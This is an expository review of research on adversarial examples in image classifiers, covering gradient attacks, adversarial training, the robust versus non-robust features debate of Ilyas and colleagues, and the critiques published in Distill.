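# Robust and non-robust features in adversarially trained networks, and Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of feature purification

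## Adversarial examples and adversarial training before 2019

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on such inputs, recomputed as it learns, and becomes harder to fool. In 2018 researchers disagreed about why adversarial examples exist and knew little about what adversarial training changes inside a network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, later argued that networks learn patterns that predict the label but that a small change can flip. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved for a two-layer network that ordinary training leaves a small fragile residue in the neurons and that adversarial training removes it. Both papers build on definitions, attacks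 and a toy model from 2018 or earlier.

### Classifiers and how they train

A classifier is a function that takes a vector x of d numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, d is 784, one number per pixel. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072. ImageNet, which is also used often in this literature, contains larger photographs.

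A neural network computes its label in layers of simple units. Each hidden neuron (a unit between the input and the output) has a weight vector w and a bias b. It takes the dot product ⟨w, x⟩, which is large when the input points the same way as w, subtracts b, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The usual choice is ReLU, where ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), so the neuron outputs zero until the input lines up with w by more than b. A two-layer network with m hidden neurons adds up their outputs with weights a₁ to aₘ:

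f(x) = a₁·ReLU(⟨w₁, x⟩ − b₁) + … + aₘ·ReLU(⟨wₘ, x⟩ − bₘ)

With two classes, +1 and −1, the sign of f(x) is the predicted label.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network with weights θ does on input x with true label y. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to θ, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step in the opposite direction. Clean training is this process applied to unmodified data.

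### Small changes that flip the label

Attacks on classifiers predate the current interest in deep networks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, work dating from 2013) used gradients to get malicious inputs past several common kinds of classifier. The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Given an image x and a wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the shortest vector r that makes the network assign that label to x + r. An exact search is too hard, so they used an approximation, and found a visually indistinguishable adversarial example for every image they tried in every network they studied. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the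 change evidently matters far more than its size, since the network still classified 51% of digits correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable.

To compare attacks, researchers must fix a perturbation radius ε, which is the largest change δ the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The l2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. The two can differ widely. For example, a change of 0.06 to each of 10,000 coordinates has an l-infinity norm of 0.06 and an l2 norm of 6.

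An attacker who knows the weights can find a good δ cheaply, by taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights. Near x the loss is roughly L(x) + ⟨∇ₓL, δ⟩, and the fast gradient method (FGM) picks the δ within the radius that makes the second term largest. Under the l2 norm this is a step of length ε along the gradient. Under l-infinity it is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL),

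which moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this second version. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST it made a linear classifier wrong on 99.9% of the test images and a deeper network wrong on 89.4%.

One step relies on the straight-line approximation holding all the way to the edge of the allowed region. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes the natural repair, which is to take many small steps and clip the result back into the region after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

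xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π moves a point that has strayed outside the radius back to the nearest allowed one.

### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as a single formula:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

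The expectation E is taken over inputs and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. In practice, each training step uses PGD to perturb a batch of images against the current network, then does ordinary gradient descent on the perturbed images with their true labels.

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly for every δ within the radius added to them. No practical attack tries every δ, so robust accuracy measured with PGD is an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack can lower the measured value.

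The scheme might not have worked, because the inner problem has many local maxima and PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that gradient-based attackers will rarely do much better than PGD, though it does not rule out isolated points with higher loss that gradient methods miss. Danskin's theorem partly justifies the outer step, because it implies that the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid descent direction for the whole problem. The theorem requires a smooth loss, which ReLU networks do not have, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in training.

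The results of adversarial training depended on the strength of the attack used to generate training examples and on the size of the network. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an even mix of clean and one-step adversarial examples, which reduced the error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii, a network trained only on one-step examples overfits to them and has no resistance to PGD. They also found that small networks trained against PGD learned to predict a single class for every input, even when clean training of the same network succeeded. With enough capacity, their MNIST network reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy at l-infinity radius 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy at a radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, compared with 95.2% clean accuracy for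 the same architecture after clean training.

### Transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another that was trained independently. Any account of what causes adversarial examples has to explain this transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained networks on each. The smallest changes that fooled a network trained on the first half caused only 5.9% error in one trained on the second. When they scaled the same changes up to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while random noise of the same size caused less than 3%.

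Later work extended and qualified the finding. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) covers transfer between different machine-learning techniques and reports attacks on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, carried out without knowledge of their internals. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that on ImageNet, examples meant only to cause some error transfer easily, but those that existing methods aimed at a particular wrong label rarely produced that label on another network. On MNIST, however, Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

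### What researchers took the cause to be

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny "pockets" of very low probability, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every input, much as there is a rational number near every real number. A related suspected cause was overfitting, in which a network memorises quirks of its training set. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks trained on different data counts against both explanations, because those networks should have different quirks.

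Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed adversarial examples to excess linearity. If a neuron's weights have average magnitude m, then shifting each of d coordinates by ε in the direction of the weight's sign changes the dot product by ε·m·d. The l-infinity size of the shift stays at ε while its effect grows with d, so in high dimension many invisible changes add up to a large change in the dot product. This explains why linear classifiers are vulnerable, and also why adversarial examples transfer between models, since classifiers that learn the same task end up with similar weights. The explanation is weaker for deep networks because it needs the network to be close to linear between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that the two lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more non-linearity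 along the attack direction than along a random one.

Another view was that the training sets were too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two Gaussian clouds, one per class, in d dimensions. With the noise level they chose, a single example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for robust accuracy at a constant l-infinity radius grows roughly like √d for any learning algorithm. They found a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images.

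The geometric explanation is that in high dimensions even a tiny region lies close to most points. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. They proved that any model that misclassifies a fixed fraction of the sphere has errors within a distance of order 1/√d of the average point, where d is the dimension. Shafahi and colleagues showed more generally that if the density of the data stays bounded, the chance that a given input is misclassified or has an adversarial example nearby tends to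 1 as the dimension grows (restated in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, 2026). Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasize instead the many directions that lead off a low-dimensional surface of real data into regions where the network was never trained to be correct.

This may not carry over well to photographs. Measurements in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) suggest that this kind of concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws a similar conclusion, partly because real images are very different from uniform samples from a sphere.

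### A toy model where accuracy and robustness conflict

Most of these accounts treat adversarial examples as a defect that could in principle be repaired without losing anything useful. Two papers from 2018 gave some reason to doubt that. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* compares 18 ImageNet networks and finds that the more accurate ones tend to be vulnerable to smaller perturbations. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, finds that clean accuracy fell as networks were trained against larger perturbation radii. These are its CIFAR-10 figures for l-infinity attacks.

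| Radius | Robust accuracy after clean training | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Clean training gave 92.20% clean accuracy. On small subsets of MNIST, by contrast, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, apparently because the adversarial examples served as extra training data, but the benefit disappeared as the training set grew.

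To explain the conflict, Tsipras and colleagues built a data distribution simple enough to solve by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate x₁ equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is an independent Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. A "feature" here is one coordinate of the input.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak coordinate matches the label only about 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 independent coordinates keeps the mean at 0.03·y but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. This is considerably more accurate than x₁, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on the weak coordinates.

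An attacker can now shift every weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label. The average of the weak coordinates then has mean 0.03·y − 0.06·y = −0.03·y, which is three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses this average drops to about 0.1%. The shift is small compared with each weak coordinate's standard deviation, which is 1. It is also far too small to change the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy under attack. Tsipras and colleagues therefore called x₁ a robust feature and the weak coordinates non-robust features, terms that Ilyas and colleagues later defined for features in general.

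Their theorem covers every classifier on this distribution. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ (δ is now an error rate), then robust accuracy at any l-infinity radius of 2η or more is at most

(p / (1 − p)) · δ

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At δ = 5%, the bound is 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

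For the proof, suppose the true label is +1 and the attacker has shifted the weak coordinates so that they have the same distribution as on clean inputs labelled −1. In 95% of cases x₁ still equals +1, and the input then looks like a clean input labelled −1 whose x₁ is wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of the clean inputs with that label. A classifier that answers +1 is right on the attacked inputs but wrong on the clean ones that look like them. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 95/5 = 19 times its error rate on clean data.

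The argument applies to any classifier, training method and amount of data, unlike the result of Schmidt and colleagues, where enough data yields a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Its assumptions all concern the data. Given the label, x₁ must be independent of the weak coordinates, the attacker's shift must turn one class's weak coordinates exactly into the other's, and x₁ must sometimes be wrong. The last assumption is the most questionable for photographs, because people seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly. If x₁ were always right (p = 1), accuracy and robustness would not conflict. Tsipras and colleagues answered that people score below machines on some benchmarks, and that a network may rely on brittle features even where a perfect robust classifier exists. The second reply is plausible, but it concerns what training finds, which the theorem does not cover.

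A second theorem covers training, for a linear classifier with a standard loss (a support vector machine). With η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975, clean training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both. A weight w on a weak coordinate raises the average score for the correct label by η·w but lets the attacker lower it by ε·w. Since ε is at least twice η, adversarial training does best by setting every such weight to zero. The model also suggests why adversarial examples transfer, because classifiers trained on separate samples from this distribution all rely on the same weak coordinates, so the same shift fools all of them.

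Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training a linear classifier to separate fives from sevens in MNIST. Clean training put weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the perturbation radius. But the features of a linear classifier are the pixels, which are fixed before training starts, so adversarial training can only change their weights. Allen-Zhu and Li later objected to the existing theory on these grounds, because the hidden neurons of a deep network learn their own features, and adversarial training may change those too.

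## The 2019 claim that adversarial examples come from predictive features

In the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, the coordinates that an attacker can easily flip are together the best predictor of the label. Ilyas and colleagues, an overlapping group at MIT, proposed in May 2019 that ordinary image datasets have the same property. On this view, datasets such as CIFAR-10 contain patterns that people cannot see, that predict the label on new images, and that a small perturbation can reverse. A network trained on clean images learns these patterns because they raise accuracy, and attacks succeed by changing them. If so, reducing overfitting or improving the architecture would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because the network is using real regularities in the data.

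### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that maps an input to a real number. It could be the value of one pixel, the activation of a neuron deep in a network, or a measure of how furry an animal looks. They shift and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, so that its units do not matter. The label y is either +1 or −1.

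A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if a correlation of at least γ remains after an attacker has added the worst allowed perturbation to every input:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. This means that its correlation with the label is positive on clean data but becomes negative under attack.

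In the toy model, the robust coordinate x₁ matches the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An attacker who can shift each coordinate by 0.06 lowers that only to 0.84. The average of the 10,000 weak coordinates, scaled to variance one, has a usefulness of about 0.95, and the same attack lowers it to about −0.95.

A classifier in this framework is a weighted vote of features, C(x) = sign(b + Σ w_f · f(x)), where w_f is the weight on feature f. The simplest loss that rewards accuracy is

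−E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ]

When this loss is multiplied out, each feature contributes only −w_f · E[y · f(x)], its weight times its usefulness with a minus sign, which does not depend on the value of f at a perturbed input. Clean training therefore slightly favors the fragile average (0.95) over the robust x₁ (0.90). Adversarial training puts a maximum over δ inside the expectation, so the loss depends on the features' values after the attack, and weight on a useful non-robust feature now raises it. The argument also applies to losses used in practice, such as the logistic loss.

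Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of a deep network's last hidden layer as its features, because the output layer is a linear classifier applied to them.

### Robust accuracy from clean training on altered images

If fragile features in the data make networks vulnerable, then clean training on images without those features should produce a robust network. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to choose which features of the CIFAR-10 images to keep.

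1. Train a ResNet-50, a standard deep image classifier, adversarially at l2 radius 0.5. Let g(x) be its last-layer activations on image x.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image x₀ at random, whatever its class.
3. Adjust the pixels of x₀ by 1,000 steps of gradient descent to make ‖g(x₀) − g(x)‖₂ as small as possible.
4. Save the altered image with the label y.
5. Train a new network on the saved images by clean training, and test it on the ordinary test set.

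Starting from an unrelated image x₀ is meant to make the features that the robust network ignores useless for predicting y. These features should keep roughly the values they had in x₀, and the class of x₀ is unrelated to y. This assumes that matching the activations doesn't change these features much, which is hard to check.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with the activations of a cleanly trained network. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

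| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Clean training on images matched to the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Clean training on images matched to the non-robust network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

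The "robustified" images included no adversarial examples computed against the network trained on them, yet that network withstood 48% of attacks at radius 0.25. Its accuracy fell by no more than 2% when Ilyas and colleagues tried PGD with up to 2,500 steps and an attack with a different loss. Starting from random noise instead of x₀ gave similar results (84.10%, 48.27% and 29.40%).

The robustified network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Some of the gap comes from overfitting, and some from differences between the altered images and real ones. At radius 0.25, robust accuracy was 77% on the altered training images, 62% on test images altered in the same way, and 48% on unaltered test images.

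This experiment counts against any theory in which some part of clean training makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same group's replies to its critics, lists batch normalisation, stochastic gradient descent and the large number of parameters as examples. All three were present in the training that produced the robust network. The altered images also do not simply encode the first network's weights, because other architectures trained on them gave the same results. However, the experiment does not provide a way to get robustness without adversarial training, because an adversarially trained network was used to select which features to keep.

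The control's images mostly look like x₀, so their labels seem arbitrary to a person. A network trained on them still classifies 87.68% of real test images correctly.

### Images relabelled with the wrong class

The relabelled-image experiment goes further by making the small perturbation the only link between an image and its label. For each training image, such as a photograph of a dog, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to find a perturbation, within l2 radius 0.5 for CIFAR-10, that made a cleanly trained ResNet-50 give a chosen label, such as "cat". They saved the perturbed photograph, which still looked like a dog, with the label "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images, by clean training, and tested it on unmodified photographs with their true labels.

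They chose the wrong labels in two ways. With random labels, each image gets a class drawn uniformly from the list, so its visible content barely predicts its label. With fixed labels, each image gets the class after its own on the list, so every bird is labeled "cat" and every deer "dog". The visible content then predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that relies on it will be wrong on the real test set. In both versions, the perturbation pushes the non-robust features towards the new label, and those features should also help predict that class in real images.

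Ilyas et al. ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal. The perturbation radius for Restricted ImageNet was 3.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

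Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because 118 of the 203 classes are breeds of dog. The CIFAR-10 result does not depend on one test set, since on CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers collected later, the networks reached 55% with random labels and 44% with fixed ones.

The fixed labels give the stronger evidence. A network that learned only from visible content would classify birds as cats and score close to zero on the correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues also scored their network against the shifted labels to measure how far it had learned this wrong rule, and it reached only 16.2%. It had therefore learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content.

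They then built the same training sets with perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network. Perturbations of this size usually don't change such a network's prediction, so they should carry little non-robust information about the new label. With fixed labels, the newly trained network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, as expected if it learned only from the visible content. With random labels it still reached 25.2%, well above chance, so something other than non-robust features evidently contributed to its accuracy.

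These results are hard to reconcile with some older explanations. If perturbations only exploited quirks of one training set, a network that learned from them should fail on new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues argue that high-dimensional geometry cannot be the whole explanation either, because adversarial training produces fairly robust networks on the same data. Against the linearity explanation, they point out that less linear classifiers are no more robust. They accept the finding of Schmidt and colleagues that robust classifiers need more data, and they attribute it to adversarial training discarding predictive features, which leaves less usable information in each example.

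### Transfer between architectures

In the toy model, adversarial examples transfer because separately trained classifiers rely on the same weak coordinates. To test whether shared non-robust features also explain transfer between real networks, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label images they had made with the ResNet-50. They also measured how often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled cleanly trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the fixed-label images were also easier to fool. The same pattern appeared when they counted an attack as successful only if the other network gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

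The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but it comes from only five architectures. An architecture that resembles the ResNet-50 might also do well on both measures because it processes images in a similar way, in which case the pattern would reflect the networks as much as the data.

### Two Gaussian clouds

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case in which they could compute everything. The model is loosely based on that of Tsipras and colleagues, but every coordinate is now Gaussian, so each class is a single Gaussian cloud. The clouds have means μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the data spread in each direction. The learner fits a mean and a covariance by maximum likelihood and then predicts

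sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

If Σ is diagonal, this gives coordinate i the weight μᵢ/σᵢ, where σᵢ is its variance. A coordinate with low variance gets a large weight even if its two means are close, because the difference between them is large compared with the noise.

The classifier therefore measures distance in units of the data's own spread (the Mahalanobis distance), while the attacker's limit is in ordinary l2 length. Where the variance is small, a step that is short in l2 is long in the data's units, and that mismatch is what a non-robust feature amounts to in this model. The first theorem gives its cost. Suppose the attacker pays a price for larger perturbations, set by a constant C. The attack then raises the loss of the cleanly trained model by

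Σᵢ ( 1 + 1/(C·σᵢ − 1) )² − d

where d is the number of coordinates. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when all the variances are equal. With C = 4 and two coordinates of variance 1, for example, the increase is about 1.6. If the variances are 1.6 and 0.4 instead, it is about 6.5, and nearly all of it comes from the narrow coordinate.

Adversarial training learns the true mean, according to the second theorem, but replaces the covariance by

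Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

Here I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, as the l2 norm does. λ shrinks as the perturbation radius grows. At radius zero, 1/λ is zero and Σᵣ equals Σ. At larger radii the identity contributes more, so the learned metric blends the data's metric with the attacker's. For example, if two coordinates have variances 1 and 0.01 and 1/λ is 0.1, the learned variances are about 1.19 and 0.14. The weight on the high-variance coordinate falls by about a sixth, while the weight on the low-variance one falls to about a fourteenth of what it was.

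The gradient of the robust classifier therefore points more closely along the line between the two class means, at least in the worst case over possible means. This may help explain the observation by Tsipras and colleagues that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people.

The blending reduces accuracy here because the maximum-likelihood rule is already the most accurate one. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a similar distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Training on it with a standard loss produces an accurate but fragile boundary, while adversarial training produces the robust one. Fragile features can therefore make a classifier vulnerable even when accuracy and robustness do not conflict. These results are for a linear classifier on fixed coordinates, and the formula for Σᵣ holds only for small radii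 and a slightly simplified attacker.

### Robust features that leak into the perturbations

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six invited comments on the work and the original group's replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each reimplemented the relabelled-image experiment and reproduced the effect. No attempted replication failed, and the disagreement was mostly about what the results meant.

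Goh's concern was that the 63.3% accuracy in the random-label version might come partly from robust features. For example, a robust feature might equal +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker might be able to shift it by at most 0.1. Random relabelling makes the feature's correlation with the label zero. An attack aimed at "cat" may then raise the feature by 0.1, and an attack aimed at "dog" may lower it by 0.1. These shifts are far too small to turn a dog into a cat, but they create a slight correlation between the feature and the new label. A network can learn from that correlation, and what it learns will work on real cats and dogs.

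To measure this leakage, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only the ten features of a robust linear CIFAR-10 classifier, whose robustness can be verified exactly. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the real test set, compared with 10% for guessing. This is a lower bound on the leakage, because robust features of a deep network might reveal more. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. It is a larger share of the 63.3% that the original paper gives for CIFAR-10.

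With fixed labels, the same procedure gave 6.81% accuracy, which is below chance. A small push cannot overcome the strong correlation between robust features and the wrong label, so the robust features only hurt accuracy. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%.

The comment made the argument depend more on the fixed-label experiment. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed that experiment partly because of this concern. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues say that robust features can become slightly correlated with random labels after the perturbation, whereas an earlier version put the correlation at exactly zero. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) revives the concern in another form by proposing that perturbations contain patterns people can recognise.

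### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build adversarial examples that contain no predictive features at all. PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, so when it turns a dog into a plane it may well make the picture bluer, and blue really does predict planes. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten further networks on the same task and looked for a perturbed image x′ that minimises

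L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the true class, and f₁ to f₁₀ are the other networks. The perturbation has to fool f while the other networks still give the right answer. A shift towards blue would affect all eleven networks, so the search avoids it and finds something peculiar to f.

Nakkiran made such examples for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, at l-infinity radius 8/255 and l2 radius 2.5, and then repeated the fixed-label experiment with them. In the table, "transfer" is the share of examples that a newly trained network also assigns to the target class. The last two columns show the accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled images when it is tested on ordinary images, measured against the true labels and against the shifted labels.

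| Attack | Fools f | Transfer | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fool the network f almost every time, but they do not transfer to other networks. A network trained on them learns to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. So adversarial examples without useful features exist close to ordinary images, but PGD tends to find examples that contain useful features.

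A second construction shows that vulnerability can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran made CIFAR-sized images that were entirely black or entirely white, with pixel values near −1 or +1, then added pixel noise of up to 0.1 and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A linear classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data. It became fragile by distorting its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels. The relabelled-image experiment had seemed to rule out this kind of overfitting as a complete explanation.

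Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause some of the vulnerability, so fixing bugs will not remove all of it. They said they had never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone is responsible. This claim is much weaker than the paper's title suggests, and easier to defend. An earlier version of the paper had described vulnerability as "rather a property of the dataset", and the NeurIPS version replaces "rather" with "also". In a footnote, Ilyas and colleagues allow that other phenomena may also cause adversarial vulnerability.

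Nakkiran's examples also give limited support to the account of transfer. When Engstrom and colleagues added them to the plot of transfer against learning for the five architectures, the new point fell close to the existing trend, with almost no transfer and almost no learning. But Nakkiran's method selects perturbations that leave other networks unaffected, so neither result is surprising.

The PGD rows of the table raise a difficulty that the exchange did not resolve. Engstrom and colleagues stressed that networks trained on the fixed-label images follow the non-robust features more than the robust ones, citing 43.7% for the true labels against 16.2% for the shifted ones. Nakkiran's l-infinity replication reversed the order, with 23.7% for the true labels and 40.4% for the shifted ones. Both results show that the perturbations contain something useful, but whether a network relies more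 on it than on the visible content seems to depend on the attack and the training setup.

Nakkiran also drew a practical consequence from the original results. Because the class names are interchangeable, someone could keep the true labels and perturb each training image towards the next class. Doing this to the whole CIFAR-10 training set, within l2 radius 0.5, could make the resulting network predict the class before the correct one on 43.7% of test images, calling cats birds and dogs deer, even though every training label was correct.

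### Learning from a network's mistakes

Another objection was that the perturbations might not be needed. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. Wallace then labelled the training images with this network's predictions and removed every image the network had classified correctly. That left 18,768 unperturbed photographs, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% on the real test set, more than the 43.7% in the fixed-label experiment.

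In another version, Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits and used it to label the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these clothing images and labels classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly.

Wallace explains the relabelled-image experiment as a special case of distillation, which transfers one network's knowledge to another by training the second on the first's outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network and therefore contain information about it. On this reading, the new network partly reconstructs the old one from its errors.

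Engstrom and colleagues accepted the experimental results and argued that these supported their own view. The second network often has a different architecture from the first, so it cannot be copying weights and must be learning the same features. For example, a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field as a frog. A second network trained on that label learns that green suggests "frog", which is useful on real images. If the first network's errors came from features that do not predict anything, the second network would learn nothing useful from them. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed to Nakkiran's adversarial examples. The labels of these examples agree with the attacked network's predictions just as well as the labels of PGD examples do, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the real classes.

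The reply answers the charge that the result is only distillation, but the green background is a robust feature that anyone can see. Given Wallace's comment, a network's learning from wrong labels shows that the labels and images together contain predictive features, but not whether those features are fragile. The evidence for fragility has to come from the small size of the perturbation and the controls in the fixed-label experiment.

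One of Wallace's examples also fits the reply less well. A small network learned 32 points in the plane with random labels. Wallace perturbed the points until the network misclassified them, then trained a second network on the perturbed points with those incorrect predictions as labels. The second network classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly, so it had recovered part of a decision boundary that reflected only chance. Engstrom and colleagues argue that a few labelled points can determine a very simple model but not a large network, which can fit far more labellings than its training data could distinguish. That makes the example a poor guide to CIFAR-10, though it does not rule out some reconstruction of this kind there.

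### What a non-robust feature is made of

The definition itself also came under attack. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked at linear features, f(x) = ⟨a, x⟩ / s, where a is a fixed vector and s is the standard deviation of ⟨a, x⟩ over the data. Their usefulness under attack splits into two terms:

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖* / s

The first term is the ordinary usefulness. In the second term, ε is the perturbation radius and ‖a‖* is the most that a perturbation of size one can change ⟨a, x⟩ by. For l2 attacks, ‖a‖* is the length of a, so a linear feature is fragile when the data vary little along its direction.

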